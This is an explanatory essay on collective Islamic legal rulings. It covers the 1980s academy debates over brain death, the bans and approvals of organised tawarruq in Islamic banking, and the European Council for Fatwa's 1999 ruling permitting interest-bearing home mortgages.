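In 1981, before either academy took up the matter, a group of Kuwaiti doctors asked the ministry of religious endowments when they could turn off a ventilator. The ministry replied that they could do so once the patient was brain-dead. Three years later it changed its position because it thought too many doubts remained about the diagnosis.

In 1985 the Islamic Organization for Medical Sciences, a Kuwaiti body led by a physician, brought jurists and doctors together to discuss when human life begins and ends. *Biomedical Scientists as Co-Muftis* (Ghaly 2015) describes an argument there over the doctors' role. The Yemeni jurist Abd al-Qadir al-Ammari wanted them to supply medical information and leave the Qur'an and hadith to the jurists. Isam al-Shirbini, an Egyptian physician, answered that neither group could examine the question alone, and that a Muslim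 physician had the right to scrutinise rulings and the evidence for them. The Jordanian jurist Muhammad Na'im Yasin proposed that everyone speak freely in the debates but that each group keep to its own field when drafting the conclusions.

Yasin's compromise failed. Physicians held five of the ten seats on the drafting committee and argued with the jurists over the draft. Yusuf al-Qaradawi, who was chairing, complained that two of the physicians had spent three days trying to force their opinion on the jurists, who had already made concessions.

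The participants settled on an intermediate position. They placed the brain-dead patient in a category that classical jurists had used for a hanged or beheaded person whose body still moves for some minutes. Padela and colleagues describe this state as "unstable" life, in which the patient is dying but not dead. Doctors could turn off the ventilator, and some legal effects of death could begin with the diagnosis, but others had to wait until the patient's heart and breathing had stopped.

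The International Islamic Fiqh Academy in Jeddah took up the subject that December. In *Life-Support Equipment* (1985), its council found several points unclear, postponed a ruling to the next session, and told the secretariat to collect the Kuwait organisation's studies and give members a clear summary.

### The vote in Amman

Muslims believe that a person dies when the soul leaves the body. No instrument can detect this, so jurists have relied on outward signs, above all the permanent stopping of breath and heartbeat. When the Academy met in Amman in October 1986, its members had to decide whether brain death was an equally reliable sign.

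The doctors argued that human life depends on the brain more than on the heart, and that whatever continues after the brain has died is at most an animal-like existence. They thought it artificial to separate brain death from cardiac death, because the brain dies soon after the heart stops, and only a machine keeps the heart going after the brain dies. They assured the jurists that doctors could diagnose brain death exactly and that the brain decays very quickly after death. They added that long ventilation distressed families and occupied beds that other patients needed. Two Jordanian doctors, al-Kurdi and al-Hijazi, submitted a detailed paper on the qualifications of the diagnosing doctors and safeguards against abuse.

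Most of the jurists began from the traditional signs of death, and many doubted the new one, brain death. Some recalled the Companions of the Cave, the young men in the Qur'an whom God put to sleep for centuries and then woke, as a warning against mistaking long unconsciousness for death. They suspected that doctors who wanted organs might be careless with the diagnosis. They also insisted that jurists should determine the consequences of death for inheritance, marriage and criminal law.

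Other jurists were ready to adapt. Mukhtar al-Sallami, a former mufti of Tunisia, argued that jurists must revise their understanding of dying as medical knowledge grows. Yasin kept the traditional definition of death as the separation of soul and body, but thought that the unmistakable death of the whole brain could show that the separation had happened.

The doubters' position fits a rule of legal reasoning called *istishab*, by which a jurist presumes that a known state continues until evidence shows that it has ended. The Jeddah Academy restated this rule in 2025, in a resolution that does not mention brain death. Under the rule, a patient who was alive yesterday counts as alive today unless there is good enough evidence that he has died. The case for brain death therefore depended on the doctors' claim that the diagnosis was certain.

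A majority accepted the claim. Under the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Life-Support Equipment* (1986), a person is dead, and "all Shariah rulings" on death take effect, when either of two signs appears. The first is that the heart and breathing have stopped completely and physicians confirm that this is irreversible. The second is that all brain activity has stopped and physicians confirm that this is irreversible and that the brain has begun to degenerate. Doctors may then remove the ventilator even if it is still keeping organs such as the heart working. The resolution was published as number 17 (5/3), but the Academy's 1988 resolution on transplants cites it as number 18.

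The council thus gave both signs the same legal effect. It did not adopt the Kuwait seminar's division of the effects into earlier and later ones, or some jurists' proposal to let doctors turn off the ventilator but postpone the legal consequences until the heart stopped.

The doubters returned to the subject at the February 1988 session on transplants. Muhammad Ali al-Bar, a Saudi physician whom Grundmann lists as a member of the Academy, said that Muslim scholars had reached a consensus on brain death. Others rejected this and warned that accepting the criterion would encourage an international trade in organs. The council nevertheless kept both signs of death in its new resolution.

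### The Makkah ruling and what depends on the date of death

The Makkah Council's 1987 ruling referred to the Jeddah decision. It required three doctors to agree that the brain had died irreversibly, a number that the Jeddah jurists had not specified. Doctors could then turn off the ventilator, but no legal consequence of death took effect until breathing and circulation had finally stopped.

| | Kuwait seminar, 1985 | Jeddah Academy, 1986 | Makkah Council, 1987 |
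|---|---|---|---|
| Who confirms brain death | Physicians, under set conditions | Physicians | Three physicians |
| Ventilator may be turned off | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Legal effects of death begin | Some at brain death, others when heart and breath stop | At brain death | When heart and breath stop |

The difference between the rulings can change who inherits. Suppose doctors diagnose a man as brain-dead on Monday and turn off his ventilator on Thursday, when his heart stops. His son dies in another hospital on Wednesday. Under the Jeddah ruling, the father died first, so the son inherits from him and the share passes to the son's own heirs. Under the Makkah ruling, the son died first, so he inherits nothing and his father inherits from him. The father's will takes effect on Monday under the Jeddah ruling and on Thursday under the Makkah ruling. His widow must normally wait four months and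 ten days before remarrying, and that period starts on the same day as the will takes effect. Ali notes in *Can Neuroscience Aid in Establishing an Islamic View of Death* that the timing of death also affects preparations for burial.

The date of death matters even more for transplants. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *A Human receiving the Organs of another Human, Dead or Alive* (1988) forbids surgeons to take an organ that a living person cannot live without, such as the heart. They may take one from a dead person to save a life or restore a basic function of the body, if the donor agreed before he died or his heirs agree afterwards. If the dead person is unidentified or has no known heirs, the authorities may consent. Nobody may sell an organ. A surgeon who removes a beating heart therefore complies with the resolution only if the donor is already dead, which is possible under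 the 1986 ruling. In 1985 the Makkah Council had also allowed donation after death, but its later ruling excludes donors whose hearts still beat.

Both bodies are based in Saudi Arabia, where hospitals have in practice followed the Jeddah Academy's standard. Surgeons there transplanted 274 organs from brain-dead patients in 1995. Doctors found that showing fatwas to relatives helped them obtain consent, although only about a third of families gave it. In Jordan, the Iftaa' Board's *When is a Patient Considered Dead* (1988) adopted the two signs of death as national guidance. The board later reaffirmed that brain death is actual death, citing the Jeddah Academy's 1986 resolution (Iftaa' Board).

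Elsewhere the Jeddah ruling had less effect. In Egypt, opposition from influential jurists kept brain death out of the law through the 1990s, which made transplants from the dead impossible. Leading jurists in Pakistan and Iran approved of such transplants, but both countries still lacked the necessary legislation at the end of that decade. In South Africa, the Majlis al-Ulama, a council of scholars in Port Elizabeth, ruled in 1994 that taking organs from a brain-dead patient is akin to murder. Ali al-Sistani, the Shia grand ayatollah in Iraq, does not accept neurological criteria for death either.

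Grundmann concludes that the success of a transplant programme depends on national conditions, and that the academies' rulings are only one factor among many. He also found that later writers almost always cited the Jeddah ruling and ignored the Makkah one. In 1991 the Muslim World League's own journal published an article stating that Islamic countries did not accept brain death medically or legally, although the League's council had ruled on the question four years earlier.

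### Physicians as "co-muftis"

Ghaly divides the work of answering a new question into establishing the facts and deriving a ruling from scripture. Jurists have long accepted outside experts' help with the first task but reserve the second for themselves. He argues that physicians took part in both tasks in the meetings of the 1980s and so became "co-muftis". They also helped to choose the subjects. Al-Bar told Ghaly that the two academies often asked him and Hassan Shamsi Basha, a Syrian cardiologist, what they should discuss in medical ethics.

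Physicians sometimes kept jurists from serious mistakes. At another Kuwait seminar, in October 1989, the Jordanian jurist Muhammad al-Ashqar defended testicle transplants, reasoning that an organ belongs to the man who receives it, so any child would be the recipient's. About ten scientists explained that the cells that produce sperm form in the donor before birth and would go on producing the donor's sperm after the transplant. They repeated each point until al-Ashqar said he had understood. He withdrew his opinion in a postscript to his paper, and in March 1990 the Jeddah Academy also ruled against such transplants.

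Bakr Abu Zayd, the president of the Jeddah Academy, sent the same seminar a paper arguing against brain death, three years after the academy had accepted it. He wrote that newborns with anencephaly, a condition whose Arabic name means "born without a brain", can live for days or weeks, so a patient who has lost only his brain stem cannot be dead. Al-Bar and the neurologist Mukhtar al-Mahdi replied that these babies lack the cerebral hemispheres but can breathe because they have a working brain stem. Abu Zayd did not attend, so his answer is unknown. The correction refutes his example but does not settle when the soul departs.

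Physicians also interpreted scripture, with little resistance. At the 1985 seminar al-Mahdi reinterpreted a hadith that describes the stages of life in the womb as three periods of forty days. These seem to place the arrival of the soul after 120 days, but he argued that the periods overlap and that the soul arrives at 84 days, when he thought the foetus reached a turning point. None of the jurists present could recall an earlier scholar who had read the hadith that way, but none criticised him.

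Some jurists objected to the practice in principle. Ahmad al-Duwayhi, a Saudi specialist in legal theory, accepts experts as a source of facts but condemns their taking part in the ruling, for which they have no training. Al-Shirbini replies that neither jurists nor experts can examine such questions alone, which is persuasive where the facts and the ruling are hard to separate. Brain death is one such case, because anyone who calls a test a test of "death" is already taking a position on the legal question.

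Jurists could seldom check what the physicians told them. Most could not read English medical journals and trusted doctors with Western degrees. When another physician dismissed al-Mahdi's view of the foetus as folklore, al-Mahdi attached a list of 21 sources, including papers from *The Lancet*. Ghaly thinks he meant it mainly to impress the jurists.

### Medical gaps in the 1986 ruling

Padela and colleagues, who are physicians, think the Jeddah jurists received too little expert help, from too few fields. The jurists' ruling became the standard citation for the claim that Islam accepts brain death, but the physicians find it hard to apply at the bedside.

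Padela and colleagues object first that the council did not specify which brain functions matter. They quote the ruling as requiring that all "vital functions" stop, while the Academy's present English text has "all brain activity", which is stricter. Both wordings differ from the view of the doctors who advised the council, all of whom supported testing only the brain stem. Most hospital protocols also test only the brain stem, and some other parts of the brain may still be working when a patient meets their criteria. A doctor who follows such a protocol has therefore not shown that all brain activity has stopped. For the same reason, Padela and colleagues say that some jurists were clinically wrong to compare the brain-dead patient to a beheaded man.

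The requirement of degeneration is even harder to satisfy. No protocol asks doctors to verify it, because they would need to examine brain tissue. Padela and colleagues cannot see why the council included it. The clause may have come from the debate that Grundmann describes, in which doctors stressed how quickly the brain decays in order to convince the doubters. If so, a claim meant to reassure the jurists became a legal condition.

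The council also required that the loss be irreversible. Padela and colleagues accept that brain-dead patients will almost certainly never regain consciousness, but they note that some brain-stem reflexes can return and that hospitals use different criteria. In 2013 doctors in the United States declared Jahi McMath dead by neurological criteria, and she survived in a coma for another four years. Arshadullah, in *The Ethics of Brain Death*, writes that her case led Muslim physicians and others to question the definition. The case weakens the assurance of certainty that the jurists heard in Amman, though one disputed diagnosis cannot show that the criteria usually fail.

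Leaving the matter to physicians did not solve these problems. In 2003 the ethics committee of the Islamic Medical Association of North America began a guide to medical ethics. The committee consulted some religious scholars but had none as members. It made the attending physician responsible for diagnosing death and offered little Islamic reasoning for accepting brain death. It also did not mention the Muslims who reject brain death, including the many Shia in southeast Michigan who follow al-Sistani. Padela and colleagues, one of whom helped to write the guide, judge that the Jeddah jurists did relatively better with the questions of their time, and would add theologians, philosophers, policy experts and transplant staff to future discussions.

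Even a better ruling might not reach the people who need it. American Muslim physicians surveyed considered themselves familiar with Islamic bioethics, but *Jurists, Physicians, & Other Experts in Dialog* (Padela, 2022) reports that Muslim clinicians do not consult the academies' analyses when they face an ethical problem.

### Replies to the critics

Recent defenders of organ donation have moved away from the claim that the brain-dead patient is simply dead. Rashid (2023), in *Unstable Life*, answers a critic who holds that nobody can know whether a brain-dead person's soul has departed, and that a legal declaration of death does not make the person dead. Rashid concedes that unstable life is not biological death. He places patients with catastrophic brain injury and irreversible unconsciousness in the category of unstable life, and defends removing their organs on that basis.

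Rashid's argument is close to the position of the 1985 Kuwait seminar, and it avoids the claim to certainty that the Jeddah ruling depends on. But it is hard to reconcile with the Academy's 1988 resolution, which allows surgeons to take a heart only from the dead. If a patient in unstable life is still alive, the argument requires an exception to that rule. If he counts as dead only for the purpose of taking his heart, jurists must explain why he is not also dead for his heirs and his wife.

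In *Muslim Disquiet over Brain-Death*, Padela (2022) suggests that bioethicists treat death as a social construct and choose the criteria for it to suit the purpose. This approach could justify one standard for turning off a ventilator and another for removing organs, and the Makkah Council's ruling already separates the two in practice. It would be harder to reconcile with the Jeddah ruling, under which a single diagnosis triggers all the legal effects of death at once.

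## Organised tawarruq: an academy's ban and the Islamic banks

Islamic banks have continued to sell organised *tawarruq* since the Jeddah Academy banned it in 2009, whereas Saudi hospitals adopted the academy's standard for brain death. Organised *tawarruq* is a chain of sales that leaves a customer with cash and a larger debt to the bank. Its defenders regard it as trade, while its critics regard it as a loan at interest under another name.

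### How tawarruq works

The word *tawarruq* comes from *wariq*, a silver coin. Suppose a customer needs 1,000 dinars and refuses to borrow at interest. Her bank buys copper for 1,000 and sells it to her for 1,100, payable in a year. Most jurists let a seller charge more for later payment. She immediately sells the copper to a dealer for 1,000 in cash, which leaves her with the money she needed and a debt of 1,100.

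In simple tawarruq, the customer handles the second sale herself. She takes charge of the copper, finds a buyer and accepts the market price, which may be only 970. If the price is rising, she may keep the copper.

In organised tawarruq the bank handles both sales. According to Ahmed and Aleshaikh's *Debate on Tawarruq*, the bank buys a standard commodity such as metal or wheat and sells it to the customer on credit. Then, as her agent, it sells the goods to a broker and pays the proceeds into her account. She signs the papers but does not need to see the goods. If the bank had lent her 1,000 at 10 percent, she would have received and owed the same sums on the same dates. That loan would be riba under the Azhar congress's resolution of 1965.

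Banks also use the chain of sales in reverse to attract deposits. A saver gives the bank 1,000 dinars. The bank buys copper in his name, buys it from him for 1,100 payable in a year, and sells it for cash. His fixed return is much like the one the Azhar council approved in 2002, except that it comes from selling copper he briefly owned.

### What earlier jurists allowed

Early Muslims argued about *'inah*, a sale closely related to tawarruq in which the customer sells the goods back to the original seller. A woman told Aisha, the Prophet's widow, that she had bought a slave from a man named Zayd for 800 on credit and sold the slave back to him for 600 in cash. Aisha condemned the deal. Ibn Abbas, the Prophet's cousin, described such sales as money for money with silk in between. Al-Shafi'i, founder of the Shafi'i school, disagreed and asked why he should not sell his property at any price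 he and the buyer wanted.

In tawarruq the second buyer is an outsider, and most of the classical jurists whom Ahmed and Aleshaikh survey allowed it for that reason. But they were wary of the first seller's involvement. A silk trader told Hasan al-Basri (d. 728) that women who bought from him on credit often asked him to resell the silk for them, because he knew the market. Hasan told him to hand over the goods and leave the buyer alone, or at most direct her to the market. Malik objected to a sale in which the goods went to a third man who was present and then straight back to the first seller.

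Ibn Taymiyya (d. 1328), an influential jurist of the Hanbali school, refused to allow even simple tawarruq. His student Ibn al-Qayyim argued that tawarruq is worse than riba, because the customer takes on the same debt and also loses money on the buying and selling. He reasoned that God's law would not forbid the lesser harm and permit the greater. The economist Mabid Al-Jarhi (2007), in *Organized Tawarruq*, calls it a common error to say that most jurists approved of individual tawarruq.

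### Two academies reject the banks' version

The Makkah Council approved simple tawarruq in 1998, provided the customer does not sell the goods back to the original seller. In December 2003 it considered the version banks were offering. The Saudi jurist Abdullah al-Mani' submitted a paper defending the banks, arguing that commercial dealings are lawful unless a text forbids them and that the product met pressing needs such as financing a government's trade deficit.

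The council rejected the product in a text that Abu Melih reproduces. It held that when a bank undertakes to sell the customer's goods, by contract or by custom, the deal resembles 'inah. It added that customers often do not take possession as a valid sale requires, and that most of the sales are fictitious, since the bank's aim is to hand over cash and get back more. In genuine tawarruq, the council wrote, the buyer owns the goods, bears the risk of losing them, and may fail to get the cash.

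The council of the Jeddah-based International Islamic Fiqh Academy met in Sharjah on 26–30 April 2009 with the Makkah rulings to consider. Its Resolution 179 (5/19), *Essence and Types of Tawaruq (Fiqh Compliant vs Bank Structured)* (2009), allowed simple tawarruq and banned the organised and reverse forms. The council reasoned that the bank and the customer collude, openly, tacitly or by custom, in a trick to exchange cash now for a larger debt later, which is riba.

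The Jeddah ban is wider than the Makkah Council's. The Council had objected to banks committing themselves to resell the goods, while the Jeddah jurists objected to the bank or its agent arranging the resale at all. They also urged banks to set up funds for interest-free loans, so that people short of cash would not have to use tawarruq. These loans, unlike tawarruq, would earn the banks nothing.

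### Conditional approval: AAOIFI and Malaysia

In November 2006, between the two bans, scholars at the Accounting and Auditing Organization for Islamic Financial Institutions (AAOIFI), which writes international standards for the industry, issued their own ruling, Standard 30. IslamicMarkets' *Monetization (Tawarruq)* has the text. Under the standard, the goods must exist and belong to the seller, and the customer must be able to collect them. The bank may not sell them for her or find someone else to do so, unless regulations leave her no other way to sell. The bank may raise cash for itself through tawarruq only when a shortage threatens its operations.

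AAOIFI's scholars described tawarruq as a way for people to avoid borrowing at interest (riba). In the appendix on legal grounds, they argued that their conditions satisfied the Makkah ruling of 2003. But they wanted banks to use tawarruq sparingly, because too much of it would crowd out the partnerships and trade for which Islamic banks exist.

Ahmed and Aleshaikh point out that the exception for restrictive regulations should rarely apply. Most countries where banks offer organised tawarruq allow Islamic banks to sell on credit, and a customer who has bought copper may then sell it as she likes. A bank that sells it for her anyway is breaking AAOIFI's standard as well as the Jeddah Academy's ban. The two bodies are therefore close to agreement on the product that banks actually sell.

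The opposing authority, the Shariah Advisory Council of Malaysia's central bank, Bank Negara Malaysia, approved tawarruq for both financing and deposits in July 2005. This gave Malaysian banks an alternative to 'inah. The central bank's detailed policy of December 2018, in IslamicMarkets' *Tawarruq*, calls for a separate contract for each sale and gives the customer a right to delivery. No clause may require her to resell, the original seller may not buy the goods back, and nobody may use the same goods in two such deals at once. Within those limits, the bank may act as her agent in both the purchase and the sale.

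| | Customer resells the goods herself | Bank resells them for her | Bank raises cash for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makkah Council, 1998 and 2003 | Yes | No, if the bank is committed to doing so | No ruling in these years |
| AAOIFI, 2006 | Yes | Only if regulations leave no other way | Only in a cash shortage |
| Jeddah Academy, 2009 | Yes | No | No |
| Malaysia's central bank, 2005 and 2018 | Yes | Yes, on conditions | Yes, on conditions |

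The Malaysian rules are based on the form of the deal. If each sale is valid and the customer is free to keep the copper, the bank's help does not turn the sales into a loan. Soon after the Jeddah ban, a sharia scholar defended this approach in *Strengthen the practice, rather than prohibiting it*, published in Islamic Finance News. He argued that modern finance needs documents and fixed procedures, so organising tawarruq cannot be wrong in itself. He gave the example of a Malaysian who wants to buy land without a separate title. Under current practice, an Islamic bank cannot use the land as the asset in a sale, so it must either provide cash through tawarruq or send the customer to a conventional bank.

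The same scholar admitted serious abuses. Sheikh Ali al-Qaradaghi had come across a deal in "spoiled" Russian aluminium that had sat in storage for more than ten years because nobody would buy it. Some sellers would not deliver even if the buyer asked. Some brokers refused audits, which strengthened the suspicion that the metal was going back to them to be sold again, much as in the case Malik had condemned. The scholar thought regulators should correct these faults and keep the product.

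The critics' main objection would remain even with better paperwork. Monzer Kahf and Barakat argued in 2005 that no client would enter such a complicated process unless the bank promised her the money at the end. If they are right, the client's legal right to collect the copper is weak evidence that she meant to buy it.

### The banks after the bans

The Makkah ruling of 2003 did not stop banks in Saudi Arabia itself from offering organised tawarruq. *Organised tawarruq in Islamic law*, a 2007 conference paper, quotes the National Commercial Bank's description of its Taysir al-Ahli product, in which the client buys commodities on credit and sells them for cash with the bank's help.

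*Tawarruq resolution raises many questions* (Parker 2009) reported that bankers at first welcomed the 2009 ban in principle but asked whether it covered their existing contracts, which they called commodity murabaha. The chief executive of CIMB Islamic, a Malaysian bank, stressed that classical tawarruq was acceptable. In *What are the consequences and significance of the UAE's withdrawal*, published in Islamic Finance News, a commentator took the ruling to ban only reverse tawarruq and concluded that it would not directly affect most Gulf institutions. The commentator misread the ruling, because the council had named both organised and reverse tawarruq in the same sentence.

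Ahmed and Aleshaikh, who discuss the 2009 ban, describe extensive use of organised tawarruq for lending and deposits, particularly in some Gulf states. In Malaysia it was common enough for *Survey on Sharīʿah non-compliant events in Islamic banks* to examine breaches of Islamic law in tawarruq financing at 16 Islamic commercial banks. Bank Negara issued a policy on the product in 2015 and replaced it with the present one in 2018.

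Bank Negara can punish a Malaysian bank for breaking its rules, whereas a bank that ignores the Jeddah Academy faces no penalty from it. Under Bank Negara's policy, as reproduced by IslamicMarkets, breaking a mandatory rule may lead to enforcement action, so a bank that uses the same copper twice risks a penalty.

The Academy had no power over hospitals either, but its 1986 ruling permitted transplants that Saudi surgeons already wanted to perform. In its 2009 ruling, the Academy told banks to give up a source of profit. A council that cannot enforce its rulings probably has more influence when it permits something than when it forbids it.

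### Sharia boards

An Islamic bank appoints and pays a panel of jurists, called a sharia board or committee, to approve its products and check its operations. By Sabry's loose definition, a board of three scholars who consult one another is practising collective ijtihad. Sharia boards meet far more often than academies do. The committee at Malaysia's Bank Muamalat had met nine times in 2024 by 12 August.

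Scholars have a conflict of interest because the bank pays them. A scholar who rejects a profitable product costs his employer money, and the bank may prefer a more lenient scholar when his term ends. Boards also disagree with one another. Hussain, Hassan and Hasan (2015) write in *Analysis on the Development of Legislations Governing Shariah Advisory Council* that Malaysia set up its central council in 1997 to harmonise the differing opinions of the committees at banks and Islamic insurers.

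One scholar may also sit on several boards. HSBC Amanah, HSBC's Islamic bank in Malaysia, appointed Zaharuddin Abdul Rahman to its committee in July 2026, and he also chairs the committees of at least two other Malaysian financing bodies. A scholar with several seats brings the same opinions to institutions that are supposed to review their products independently, and has less time for each. But he also depends less on any one client, so he can more easily say no. One example isn't enough to tell how common the practice is or which effect is stronger.

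The boards' defenders can point out that al-Shafi'i permitted 'inah more than a thousand years before Islamic banks existed, so their payments could not have influenced him. They can also argue that the work requires expertise. Zaharuddin's 18 years in the field include product design, legal advice and audit, and few jurists without such experience could follow a commodity contract. A scholar who had never seen such a contract would have been unlikely to find the unsaleable aluminium.

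These points are fair, but the early jurists who accepted tawarruq told the first seller to stay out of the second sale, and that is the condition banks most need to relax. Fees cannot be the only reason scholars relaxed it, because Malaysia's central council did so without working for any particular bank. Its members may have wanted Islamic banking to survive against conventional competitors. *The Model of Istinbat by the Shariah Advisory Council* reports allegations that some products the council approved break Islamic law, and blames the lack of a firm method for reaching rulings.

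Malaysian law gives board members some protection. A bank that wants to dismiss one must justify the decision to Bank Negara, the central bank. When a member leaves, both he and the bank must notify Bank Negara within fourteen days.

### Resolution 262

At its Doha session in May 2025, the council of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy in Jeddah declared the Academy's resolutions "a supreme Sharī‘ah reference" for the OIC's member states and for Muslim communities everywhere. In the same resolution, 262 (7/26), the council said that Sharia boards must comply with the Academy's resolutions and avoid products it has prohibited. These include organised tawarruq, although the council did not mention it by name. The council also said that managers must not use their authority in ways that compromise board members' independence.

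The resolution's seven clauses contain no rule on who should pay board members or how many boards one scholar may join. The council reaffirmed the criteria for boards' rulings that it had adopted in Sharjah in 2009, at the session that banned organised tawarruq. The boards, whose members are paid by the banks, have the duty to avoid banned products. The council gave regulators, who could penalise a bank, a duty only over *sukuk*, investment certificates that are meant to make their holders part-owners of real assets.

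Bank Negara was already moving in the other direction. In June 2024 it had issued new rules for secured lending between Islamic banks, including lending through commodity murabaha, according to *Bank Negara issues Policy Document on Islamic Collateralised Funding*, a note by the law firm Skrine. The rules were due to take effect on 30 June 2025, less than eight weeks after the Doha session closed.

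## The European Council for Fatwa and Research and home mortgages

Muslims who wanted to avoid interest could turn to tawarruq in the Gulf or Malaysia, but in western Europe in the 1990s they mostly had to deal with conventional banks. In October 1999 the European Council for Fatwa and Research, a private body of about thirty Sunni scholars, allowed them to take an interest-bearing mortgage to buy a family home. The Council still held that bank interest is riba, as the International Islamic Fiqh Academy in Jeddah had in *Real Estate Financing for Housing Construction and Purchase* (1990), but it argued that Muslims living outside Muslim countries could have an exception.

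### A council without a state

The Federation of Islamic Organisations in Europe, an umbrella group with an outlook close to that of the Muslim Brotherhood, the Islamist movement that began in Egypt, set up the Council in London in March 1997. The Federation dates from 1989 and now calls itself the Council of European Muslims, as Cascino notes in a study of the fatwa council's journal. Its French member had already brought scholars together twice in the early 1990s to discuss interest, citizenship and the headscarf, but few people heard what they decided. Alexandre Caeiro, who attended four of the Council's sessions between 2002 and 2004, writes in *The making of the fatwa* (2011) that the Federation's leaders wanted a permanent body that would publish its answers. Yusuf al-Qaradawi, who had struggled with the physicians at the Kuwait seminar of 1985, became its chairman.

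No government appoints the members, so the Council falls outside the stricter reading of the UAE conference's definition of collective ijtihad. But states have helped it indirectly. When Caeiro wrote, a foundation belonging to a member of Dubai's ruling family paid for the Council and for the Islamic centre in Dublin where it is based. Egypt's ministry of religious endowments paid the centre's imam, Hussein Halawa, who was also the Council's secretary-general.

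Under the Council's statutes, a member must have formal training in Islamic law, good Arabic and good conduct, know the society around him, live in Europe and win the approval of most existing members. Scholars from elsewhere may join if they visit often and share European Muslims' concerns, but they may not exceed a quarter of the membership. Their share rose further around 2000 because the leaders hoped well-known muftis would protect the Council from criticism by other Islamic institutions. All the members Caeiro counted were men, and most were Arabs. Britain had six members and France had five.

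The visitors dominated the meetings. Many of them lived in the Gulf, spoke at the academies in Jeddah and Makkah or sat on the sharia boards of Islamic banks. They gave the opening speeches, and sessions did not start until they arrived. Most of the members who lived in Europe had weaker credentials and spoke less, but they knew how a ruling would be received in their own countries. They supplied the facts, as the physicians had in Kuwait, but unlike the physicians they were full members.

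### The jurisprudence of minorities

Classical jurists wrote mainly for Muslims under Muslim rule. Since the 1990s some scholars have argued that Muslims elsewhere need a body of rulings suited to their situation, which they call the jurisprudence of minorities (*fiqh al-aqalliyyat*). Taha Jabir al-Alwani, an Iraqi jurist in Virginia, first used the term in 1994, when the Fiqh Council of North America told American Muslims that they could take part in elections. Al-Qaradawi at first preferred "jurisprudence of life in a foreign land", but by 1999 he was using al-Alwani's term to explain why Europe needed its own council. He said the council would complement the older academies in one special field and not compete with them.

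His 2001 book on the subject argues that jurists should relax some rules for Muslim minorities because they must live under laws that partly contradict Islamic law. He did not think this meant giving up the sources. Jurists have long accepted that a fatwa may change with time, place and circumstance, and advocates of minority jurisprudence count living in Europe as such a circumstance.

The Council has reinterpreted an authentic hadith that bars Muslims and non-Muslims from inheriting from each other. Under that rule, a European who converts to Islam would lose his share of his non-Muslim parents' estate. The Council ruled that he may inherit, reasoning that the "unbeliever" in the hadith is someone at war with Muslims, which his parents are not. *Fatwas in Which the European Council Departed from the Four Schools*, an Arabic study in Qatar University's repository, finds 21 points on worship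 and family law alone where the Council departed from the settled view of all four Sunni schools.

### The resolution of October 1999

The Council considered mortgages at its fourth ordinary session, in Dublin on 27–31 October 1999. Members heard papers for and against, debated them and adopted Resolution 2/4 by majority. Salah al-Sawi, an Islamic jurist then living in the United States, reproduces the full resolution and the dissent in his critique, *A Polite Reconsideration of the Fatwa Permitting Interest-Based Mortgages for Buying Homes* (2001).

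Muslims in Europe had told the Council that mortgage instalments were about the same as rent and sometimes lower. Suppose a family in Dublin pays 900 euros a month in rent. After twenty years it has spent 216,000 euros and does not own its home. If it instead borrows 130,000 euros to buy a house and repays 900 a month for twenty years, it spends the same amount and owns the house, but 86,000 euros of the payments are interest.

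The Council gave two grounds for letting the family borrow, the first of which was necessity. Jurists distinguish necessity, without which a person cannot survive, from need (*hajah*), without which a person survives but in hardship. The Council relied on a further maxim, also found in article 32 of the Ottoman *Mecelle*, that need can count as necessity.

It then argued that renting does not meet the need for a home. A landlord may evict a family that grows or has many guests, and a tenant who grows old or loses his income may become homeless. Owners can settle near a mosque, an Islamic school and other Muslims, and can alter the house to suit their religious life. The Council also argued that the Muslim community as a whole needed home ownership, because it would have more time to serve society and spread Islam if its members did not have to work so hard to pay rent.

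The second ground was a Hanafi opinion. Abu Hanifa and his student Muhammad al-Shaybani held that a Muslim in *dar al-harb*, the "territory of war", may make contracts with non-Muslims that would be invalid in Muslim territory, including contracts involving riba. According to the Council, the Hanafis divide the world into only two parts, so the term covers every country outside Muslim territory, even a peaceful one. The Council added that Islamic law requires Muslims in a non-Muslim society to keep the rules that concern them personally, such as those on worship, food and marriage, but not to set up an Islamic financial system there. It argued that if they refuse the local contracts, they will bear the costs of the system and never share in the gains.

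The Council anticipated the objection that the Hanafi opinion is usually taken to cover a Muslim who receives interest, whereas a home buyer pays it. It answered that al-Shaybani and other early Hanafis had set no such limit, and that the buyer benefits anyway because he ends up owning the house. IslamOnline and the Muslim Association of Canada's *Usurious Loan for House in Non-Muslim Country* both reproduce the English version in circulation, which mistakenly presents the objection that the Muslim gets no benefit as part of the Council's reply.

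The English version also includes a third argument. The Qur'an mainly condemns taking interest, and jurists forbade paying it to block the way to taking it. According to this argument, something forbidden only as a means becomes permissible when there is need.

The Council attached conditions to the permission:

- No Islamic alternative is available.
- The house will be the buyer's main residence, for himself and his family.
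- He has no other house that is sufficient for him.
- He does not have enough spare wealth to buy it any other way.

The ruling does not cover property bought for trade. The Council also asked Muslims to found their own housing companies and to persuade European banks to sell houses by instalments at a higher price instead of lending. It granted the permission because neither option was available "at present", so the permission should lapse wherever either is available.

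### The dissenting members

The Council rarely votes. According to Caeiro, its leaders redraft a text until they have met most objections, because members think a fatwa gains authority as it comes closer to consensus. For the same reason, they discourage members from attaching dissents. The mortgage ruling made this practice hard to maintain.

Muhammad Fu'ad al-Barazi of Denmark and Suhaib Hasan of London published their disagreement in the magazine *al-Da'wah* in January 2000. They said two other members agreed with them but had left before the document was finished. Caeiro reports that three scholars resigned because the leaders did not attach the dissent to the published ruling. If Hasan was one of them, he later rejoined, since Caeiro lists him as a member in 2011.

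The two signatories argued that the Hanafi opinion failed because Europe was not at war with Muslims and because the buyer pays interest. They also argued that necessity requires a real danger to life, faith, family or property and no lawful way out, whereas most European countries had plenty of homes to rent. They lived in Europe themselves and saw no need pressing enough to count as necessity. They blamed the community's economic weakness on its disunity and on Muslims who kept their money in interest-paying banks.

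But they did not forbid such mortgages absolutely. A Muslim could take one if he could not find suitable rented housing, an interest-free loan or Islamic finance, and if the house was no bigger than he needed. Al-Sawi himself reaches a similar conclusion, but he wants a scholar to examine each case.

| | Is renting an adequate alternative? | Who may take an interest-bearing mortgage |
|---|---|---|
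| Council majority | No | Anyone who meets the general conditions |
| Al-Barazi and Hasan | Yes, if suitable housing exists | Someone with no suitable rented home and no lawful finance |
| Al-Sawi | Yes, unless it causes clear hardship | Someone whose hardship a scholar has confirmed |

The disagreement is thus largely about the European housing market. Jurists could have studied it with statistics on rents and evictions, but the resolution cites only what Muslims had told the Council. Rents and tenants' rights also differ greatly between countries, so a single answer for all of Europe is hard to defend.

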